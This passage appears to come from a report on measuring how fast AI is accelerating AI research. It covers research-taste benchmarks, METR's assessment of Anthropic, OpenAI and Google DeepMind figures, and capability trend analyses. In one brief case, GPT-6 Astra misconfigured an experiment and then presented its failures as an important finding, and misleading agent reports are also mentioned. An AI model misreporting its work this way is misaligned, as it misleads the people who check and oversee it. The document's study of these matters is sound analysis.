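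GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. But the same runs show no acceleration when scored on the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took. On that measure, the models' performance relative to the experts has doubled about every 15 months since 2023.

These two trends are compatible, because a model that catches up with the expert in half the time may finish only slightly ahead if further gains are hard to find. The compute multiplier is a better guide to how far AI can stretch a limited supply of experiment compute, while final scores better show whether AI can get results that people can't. A forecaster could use the same experiments to argue either that progress has suddenly sped up or that it has stayed on trend.

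The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky one. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

### Why the results differ

InnovationEval and TasteVal seem to contradict each other, but they set very different problems.

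| | InnovationEval | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Invent a method that beats a strong existing one | Get the best score on a set problem |
| Computing per run | 3,000 GPU-hours | 40 GPU-hours |
| AI's job | Ideas, code, analysis and report | Designing and interpreting experiments |
| Human comparison | A successful published method | Best expert attempt under the same conditions |
| Best result | 15% of the human gain | 2.3 times the experts' compute efficiency |

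Differences between the models tested can't fully explain the gap, because Fable 5.1 was tested in both. Its TasteVal multiplier was about 1.7, at least roughly level with the best experts, but it failed to make SDPO work even though it had probably seen the paper.

An agent can do well on TasteVal without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality, and none contained a fundamentally new component. Most of the successful ones combined known techniques. Similarly, 72% of the experts' solutions were combinations and none was an invention. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found only three novel approaches among 252 solutions by AI agents to AI research tasks. Sol also relied on known techniques in InnovationEval. Both tests may therefore reveal the same skill at using known techniques, which is enough to beat experts on TasteVal but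 far from enough to do so on InnovationEval.

TasteVal's tasks are also unusually easy to check. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and involves little random variation. Jaffe and Sherburn made harder versions of four tasks by hiding the scoring method, so models had to find their own way to measure progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither fall is statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts had worked with the scores visible. Still, if real research tends to lack a clear score, Opus 5.5's lead over the experts may shrink or disappear there.

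The length of the runs probably matters too. InnovationEval gave agents 75 times as much computing, which gave them much more opportunity to pursue a bad idea or run out of good ones. Agents have become better at using long runs, but even on TasteVal, only 43% of Fable 5.1's runs improved their solution after the first 30 hours.

On the TasteVal tasks, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 with the fixed coding agent and 0.80 when it wrote its own code. Using a separate coding agent therefore makes little difference on short, well-defined tasks. But because that agent writes the code, TasteVal's main results can't show whether a model would fail to turn a good idea into working code. Such a failure may be what held back the agents that already knew about SDPO.

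### From test results to forecasts

TasteVal measures something forecasters previously had to guess. Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling rate into the AI Futures Model and used Kokotajlo's August 2026 settings for everything else. This change moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. It also raised the probability that better research taste alone would make each doubling of uplift arrive faster than the last, from 51% to 88%.

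They also revisited Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, adding the benefit of better-chosen experiments. A fully automated company would then pass the threshold for most plausible values of how much progress speeds up with better researchers. If a third of research spending still went to people, the company would pass only for the higher values, and it would not pass at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

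Jaffe and Sherburn call these exercises naive extrapolations. The exercises assume that the pace since December 2025 will continue and that results from one chip carry over to research on huge clusters. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months for another year, it would rise from 2.3 to 37. A model would then match the experts' 40-hour results in about an hour, which leaves time for very few experiments, so the trend may not last that long on tasks of this size.

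The extrapolation to superintelligence also assumes that AI is improving as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments, and there is little evidence for that. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR included tasks that call for this kind of judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. METR staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

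Judgement about research problems is hard to test because experts disagree. Anthropic asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals and looked for cases where they agreed. Even so, it estimates that human researchers agree with the resulting 92 answers only 77% of the time. A test based on expert opinion also can't show that an AI has better judgement than the experts.

People still have to find and fix AI's mistakes, so passing a test doesn't translate directly into uplift. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave AI models real work from Epoch AI and graded the results as if an employee had produced them. The best models met 65% of the criteria, but every piece of work would have needed revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as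 an important finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even these newer models fell short of the standard for employees.

A simple calculation shows how much checking matters. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and a person checks every result and redoes the failures. If checking takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the task, the speed-up is:

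1 ÷ (c + 1 − p)

If an agent succeeds 50% of the time and checking its work takes 10% as long as doing the work, the speed-up is 1.7 times. Raising the success rate to 90% increases the speed-up to 5 times. But if checking takes half as long as the work, an agent with a 50% success rate saves no time, and one with a 90% success rate gives a speed-up of only 1.7 times. Misleading reports like those in InnovationEval make checking slower, so they can cancel much of the benefit of a more capable model.

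To estimate what faster coding adds to a researcher's total output, METR (2026) uses the formula:

uplift = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is the coding speed-up, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Suppose coding took half the researcher's time and AI makes coding five times as fast. The uplift is 1.7 if extra code can't replace any other work (σ = 0), 2.2 if σ is 1, and 3 if σ is 2. METR tested a range of values because nobody knows which is right for AI research. Controlled tests can help estimate g, but β and σ depend on how researchers at AI companies spend their time.

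## What measurements inside AI companies show

Only an AI company's own records show how its researchers spend their time, how much computing they use and how good its unreleased models are, and outsiders seldom see those records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the fullest outside study so far, concluded that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published their own figures, and Google DeepMind's show no such speed-up.

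### METR's access to Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR's own list of the data, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes measurements from several stages of training and forecasts of a future model's results.

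The team worked from records and interviews and never asked for access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic could also turn down individual requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it splits its compute between capabilities and safety.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

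Those redactions are the main weakness of the public report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be true, but METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might still have reached a different figure.

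### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, Anthropic's models gain in one year roughly what used to take two. Bot Mutiny gives the full set of estimates.

| Calculation | Acceleration factor |
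|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the index | 1.1–2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only random scatter within one analysis. It excludes uncertainty about which analysis to use, which matters at least as much, as the second row shows. A milestone two years away at the old pace would arrive in about 13 months if progress were 1.9 times as fast, about 22 months if it were 1.1 times as fast, and about 8 months if it were 2.9 times as fast.

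METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration is a measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the comparison with their models would be distorted and the higher figure would still hold. The benchmarks behind the index are also close to saturation, meaning the best models already get nearly everything right, so new models have little room to show gains.

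Much of the evidence for acceleration comes from models that the public has never used. Mowshowitz points out that, with released models alone, one can argue that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. Adding the latest ones raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in Anthropic's documentation for a recent Haiku model. Since a few models changed the estimate that much, it could change again as more are added.

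The result surprised Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who has published his own models of AI research productivity and had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. The result is therefore unlikely to merely reflect the team's expectations.

All these figures describe well-specified tasks, where answers can be checked by a computer or against a marking scheme. METR is uncertain how performance on such tasks relates to broader real-world abilities. If Anthropic's acceleration is limited to such tasks, the factor of 1.9 would justify earlier forecasts for programming and mathematics but would be of little use in forecasting progress on work that is hard to grade.

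### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The rest of its reasoning is redacted, so the 80% is the hardest number in the assessment to check.

METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". So if AI caused Anthropic's acceleration, this is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, with people still directing the work. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic added people and chips throughout, so this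 finding doesn't show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Ruling out training compute leaves experiment compute as a rival explanation. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing for their experiments, since ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt:

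rate of algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Suppose algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast as before. If experiment compute has stayed on its old trend, AI must have raised effective labour 5.3-fold, because 5.3^0.55 is 2.5. If the company also raised experiment compute to 2.5 times its old trend, a 2.5-fold rise in labour would be enough. On a logarithmic scale, labour would then account for 55% of the faster algorithmic progress and compute for 45%. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's overall acceleration.

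This conclusion depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers from the incentive. It also depends on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, then in one sense AI caused the whole acceleration. But a forecaster still needs to separate the two channels, because a chip shortage would stop only one of them. Tadepalli concludes from the same distinction that the argument favours rules restricting research compute.

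### What Anthropic told the public

Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic had become less confident in this judgement because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

The private version, which METR read, was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

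A difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic set a threshold at 2. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, defines "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

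Nobody can measure the acceleration accurately enough to say whether Anthropic was above or below 2. METR's interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the two conditions also differ. If the total acceleration is 1.9 and AI caused 80% of it, AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic said in November, in the filing for its planned share sale, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

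An earlier review by METR (2026) shows how weak the evidence in such reports can be. It examined Anthropic's February report, which relied partly on a staff survey about what Claude could do. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation, which METR reported finding six months later.

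### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

An acceleration factor of 2 may require a much larger uplift. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards in three steps from METR's finding to the uplift that would produce it.

Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. METR found that training compute had not grown faster than before, so better algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. In the earlier example, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, with a factor of 4 from training compute and a factor of 3 from algorithmic efficiency. Progress twice as fast means growth of 12 × 12 = 144-fold a year. Training compute still contributes a factor of 4, so efficiency has to grow 36-fold a year, which is 3.3 times as fast as threefold growth. Cotra's own assumptions give 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to 2 to 3 because both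 the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

To convert the speedup in algorithmic progress into an increase in labour, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally. The rate of algorithmic progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra's last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, and Anthropic's human workforce is still growing at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold progress at its new speed. She estimates that after several months the necessary uplift is perhaps 10, though she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible.

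A tenfold uplift would take more than ten times as many researchers, because ten people don't get ten times as much done per hour as one person. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside, so that they think, read, talk and type ten times as fast. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring any number of people.

The table shows how the result of the second step changes with the assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, the assumptions are that algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast as before, experiment compute stays on its old trend, and ideas have not yet become harder to find.

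| Assumption | Uplift needed |
|---|---|
| Labour has an exponent of 0.5, as Cotra assumes | 6.3 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.55, as in Greenblatt's model | 5.3 |
| Labour has an exponent of one third | 16 |
| Labour has an exponent of 0.2 | 98 |
| Overall acceleration is only 1.4, with 80% of it due to AI | 2.7 |
| Experiment compute has also risen to 2.5 times its old trend | 2.5 |

An exponent of one third corresponds to Ho and Whitfill's weights, and 0.2 to the middle of Kwa's range. An uplift of 98 is hard to believe, so if METR's estimate is right, either labour matters more than Kwa assumed or something other than labour drove the acceleration. The last two rows matter more for Cotra's conclusion. Each replaces one assumption with an alternative that a serious source has proposed, and each cuts the uplift to below 3. (For the row with an acceleration of 1.4, algorithms and training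 compute contribute equally to normal progress.)

The third step is even more sensitive. If efficiency normally triples every year and now improves 2.5 times as fast, it will be about 50% above its old trend after three months. With returns to research of 1, keeping up that pace then takes 50% more research effort. Research effort grows only with the square root of labour, so this takes 2.3 times as much labour, which raises the required uplift from 6 to 14. The required uplift would be about 33 after six months and more than 150 after a year.

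METR's acceleration has lasted about a year, and nobody reports an uplift near 150. Even if AI drove the acceleration only for the last six months, the required uplift would be 33, well above what staff report. So one of the calculation's assumptions must make the required uplift too high. Ideas may be getting harder to find more slowly than the calculation assumes, or METR's central estimate may be too high. Extra experiment compute would also explain the gap, as Tadepalli argues. Cotra's tenfold figure is a reasonable central guess only if AI's contribution is recent or new ideas are still fairly easy to find.

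### What staff report about themselves

Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally say internal models now give them an uplift of about 12, which she finds surprisingly close to her estimate. Running her calculation forwards gives the overall acceleration each reported uplift would produce, assuming that labour has an exponent of 0.5, algorithms supply half of normal progress and ideas have not become harder to find.

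| Reported uplift | Algorithmic progress | Overall acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 2, from technical workers in early 2026 | 1.4 times as fast | 1.2 |
| 4, from Anthropic engineers using Claude Mythos Preview | 2 times as fast | 1.5 |
| 12, from Anthropic staff in autumn 2026 | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 |

If staff overestimate themselves by a factor of 1.5, as developers did in METR's 2025 trial, the 12 becomes 8 and the overall acceleration becomes 1.9, the same as METR's figure. The exact match is a coincidence of round assumptions and does little to confirm either number. An overestimate by a factor of 3 would give an overall acceleration of 1.5, which is still just inside METR's interval.

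People may also understand the question differently. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning for a fourfold uplift: the company would be equally happy to keep today's AI or to have no AI and have each technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Its author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this. Someone who finishes four times as many coding tasks may honestly report an uplift of 4 while falling far short of this standard. Cotra's tenfold estimate uses the strict meaning, but the informal reports may not.

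METR's survey of technical workers, published in May, shows a slower rise. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. Anthropic's staff already report a figure almost five times that forecast. They have better models and far more computing power, but a gap this size probably also reflects a difference in the questions or in the people who answered.

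Counting output avoids relying on people's perceptions of their productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. But Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since AI can write more lines without accomplishing more.

In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa calculated the uplift that the code figure would imply if each line were as useful as before. Every model he tried gave an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree. For example, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 1, then eight times as much code means an uplift of √8, or 2.8. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase is fourfold and the uplift is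 2. By the same formula, a tenfold uplift from coding alone would require a hundred times as much code. AI would have to help with much more than coding to bring Anthropic's staff close to Cotra's figure.

### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has published two accounts of its own research. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said its researchers use coding agents all day, often several at once, and that they write code faster and run more experiments.

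For every eight-hour day a person worked in OpenAI's research organisation, the company's agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 such days. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time, not discoveries or successful experiments, so it can't show that research goes three times as fast. An agent may spend a day on a failed idea, or an hour on something that would have taken a person a week. OpenAI also warned that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

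OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), divides its measurements into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include the cost of agents relative to staff and how researchers divide their time. The outputs include lines of code, the number of experiments and OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Only the index bears directly on the acceleration factor. The amount of code and the number of experiments can grow without the models improving any faster, for instance if researchers now run tests they would once have rejected as unpromising.

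The November figures on delegated work show that the agents' success varies widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models.

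An AI agent's weakest skill largely determines the overall gain. Suppose a person checks each of the agent's results, which takes a tenth as long as doing the task, and redoes the failures. Work on which the agent succeeds 79% of the time then goes 3.2 times as fast, while inference code, on which it succeeds 25% of the time, goes only 1.2 times as fast. A researcher who used to divide the day equally between the two would get through the same work 1.7 times as fast, and would spend nearly three-quarters of that time on inference code.

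These results are consistent with September's announcement that agents can do work that takes a researcher several days, even though agents completed only 46% of the tasks that take a few hours. The 46% covers work done without help, while OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction and doesn't require a particular success rate. The November figure is closer to what a manager can rely on, since the announcement describes what agents can sometimes do.

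OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents each use up to $23,000 of computing a day. A researcher paid $1 million a year earns about $4,000 per working day, so agents used at that rate would cost almost six times the researcher's salary. This spending is strong evidence that OpenAI expects the agents to be useful, but it doesn't show how useful they are, because a company racing its competitors may spend heavily on tools of unproven value.

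### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), by the news site Decrypt. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

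People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes both changes for which an engineer typed one sentence of instructions and changes for which an engineer wrote half the code. If most changes are of the first kind, the uplift from AI could be large even though people were involved in most of them.

Seven weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both statements can be true if AI's help has only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer models in mind. But a forecaster who had read only the interview would expect acceleration, unlike one who had read only the October report.

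### Why the companies' results differ

Anthropic may have accelerated more than Google DeepMind, perhaps because its researchers use agents more heavily or its best internal models are better at research. The difference may also be smaller than it appears. METR would not be surprised by a true factor of 1.3 at Anthropic, and a company with a factor of 1.2 could easily report "no significant speed-up" if its index is noisy.

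Each company also chooses and weights the benchmarks in its own index, which affects how fast the score rises. An index made up mostly of programming and mathematics problems would show an acceleration limited to those fields, while a broader index might not. Anthropic's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, so differences in how companies build their indexes can alone explain a large part of a gap between their figures.

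The measured speedup also depends on the reference period. Suppose a company's index rises by 10 points in one year, 15 in the next and 24 in the third. Progress in the third year is 1.9 times as fast as the average of the first two, but 1.6 times as fast as the fastest earlier year, which is the standard in Anthropic's policy. If an analyst fitted a straight line through all three years, the last model would look slightly above trend, and the analyst might treat the difference as noise.

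Including unreleased models brings the data closer to the present. If a company uses its best model internally for four months before releasing it, a chart of released models in October shows what the company had in June, and an acceleration that began in July won't appear. METR had scores for unreleased models at Anthropic, and these strengthened the case for acceleration. A comparison between companies is fair only if the data for each includes unreleased models and dates them the same way, such as by the day most employees could first use them.

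Explanations for above-trend results also differ. Google DeepMind pointed to compute and investment, while METR ruled out training compute at Anthropic and mostly credited AI. Neither has published the data behind its explanation, so we can't tell whether the causes differ or the two groups interpreted similar evidence differently.

Incentives could lead companies to overstate or understate acceleration in their reports. Announcing rapid acceleration attracts investors and supports calls for a slowdown, such as those Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made in September, but it also attracts regulators. A steady trend is reassuring in a safety report, while self-improving AI makes a better story in an interview about a new product. These incentives are a good reason to give more weight to METR's estimate, which Anthropic could redact but not rewrite, though they don't prove that any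 figure is wrong.

### Measurements that could separate the explanations

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., 2026) proposes metrics that companies and outside groups could track. Two would help explain a difference in pace: the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, rather than to people, and how researchers divide their time. OpenAI's November account addresses similar topics. Other metrics in the paper, such as incidents in which AI subverts its instructions, concern human oversight and wouldn't explain such a difference.

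If Anthropic really has automated more of its research than Google DeepMind, its researchers should have shifted much further from coding to choosing problems and checking results. If researchers at both companies spend their time similarly, the difference is more likely to come from how the index was built or from the reference period. Records of how researchers spend their time are also better evidence than asking them how productive they feel, though they can't show whether the freed time produced anything.

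The capital share needs a further breakdown because it rises both when a company runs more agents (AI labour) and when it runs more experiments (experiment compute). METR and Tadepalli weigh these two causes differently. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes close to what they would need. It proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify the figures.

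A company could publish the ratio of its experiment compute growth to its earlier trend without revealing how many chips it owns. At Anthropic, a ratio near 1 would support METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration. If overall progress has doubled, that ratio would probably require an uplift of 5 or more. A ratio near 2.5 would support Tadepalli's view, and an uplift of about 2.5 would be enough to explain the doubling.

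To check whether Anthropic's index is comparable with Google DeepMind's, an outside group would have to run the same benchmarks on both companies' models, including unreleased ones, and compare growth over the same dates. Neither ratio would show whether the indexes are comparable.

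## Whether public capability trends have changed pace

Outside groups run the same tests on every company's released models, which avoids the differences between the companies' own indexes. Two public measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, go back far enough to show a change of pace, and both show faster progress since about 2024. It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again once AI began doing much of the research, because the best models now succeed at nearly all the tasks in the tests.

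### How the two measures work

To estimate how long software tasks take people, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's results, which shows its chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

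A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Charts of time horizons use a scale on which each doubling takes up the same height. A straight line therefore means a constant doubling time, and a line that bends upwards means each doubling comes sooner than the last.

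Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks on a single scale. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so no single one can follow progress from old models to new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe a statistical method for stitching them together. The method gives each model a capability θ, and gives each benchmark a difficulty b and a slope a, choosing the values that best fit this equation:

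expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If a is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty scores 73%, one 30 points above scores 95%, and one 40 points above scores 98%. Because the gain from 30 to 40 points adds only 3 percentage points to the score, the index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks. The index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models were tested on the benchmarks used for each.

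On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A straight line means the best models gain the same number of points every year, but nobody knows how much real ability a point represents. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmarks can show which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, a bend in the line might come from the scale rather than from a change in the pace of AI progress. The best way to guard against this error is to check whether measures built in different ways bend at the same time.

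### The time-horizon trend

In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives both sets of doubling times, with confidence intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original tasks | Enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
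|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The recent trend is faster than the long-run trend on both sets of tasks, but its exact speed depends on the tasks. The revision lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed. In August 2025, before the revision, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 days for 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a slower doubling time of 5.7 months (4.4 to 6.8) on a different benchmark, using hand-adjusted AI estimates of how long the tasks would take humans.

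Doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated both while treating how long humans take to complete the tasks as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could lengthen or shorten every horizon by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope.

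| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

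The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

### A change of slope around 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested more formally for a break in the trend. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated the test.

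Progress had clearly sped up on three of the four measures. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

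Several upward-bending curves fitted almost as well as the two straight lines, so Epoch AI could not determine the current growth rate precisely. These fits lead to very different forecasts. The two lines imply that progress switched once to a faster, constant pace, while a hyperbola implies that it will keep speeding up.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the index scores for October 2026:

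| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 |

These scores allow a rough check for a second break. The index rose 20 points in the 14 months from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 19 points in the 14 months to October 2026. On this measure, progress continued at its faster post-2024 pace but did not speed up again. Comparing a few endpoints would miss a small acceleration or a very recent one.

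Part of the 2024 acceleration in time horizons may come from using task length as the scale for AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models crossed most of the easy stretch in 2024. METR estimates a time horizon of about 6 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later. But growth also sped up on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the mathematics index, which don't use task length, so the scale can't explain the whole change.

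### Why progress sped up

AI research automation probably did not cause the 2024 break, because AI did very little AI research at the time. Epoch AI points to three other changes. Companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether it succeeds. Models began to write out their reasoning, and companies let them use more computing power on each answer. These changes came within a few months of each other, so the trend data don't show their separate effects.

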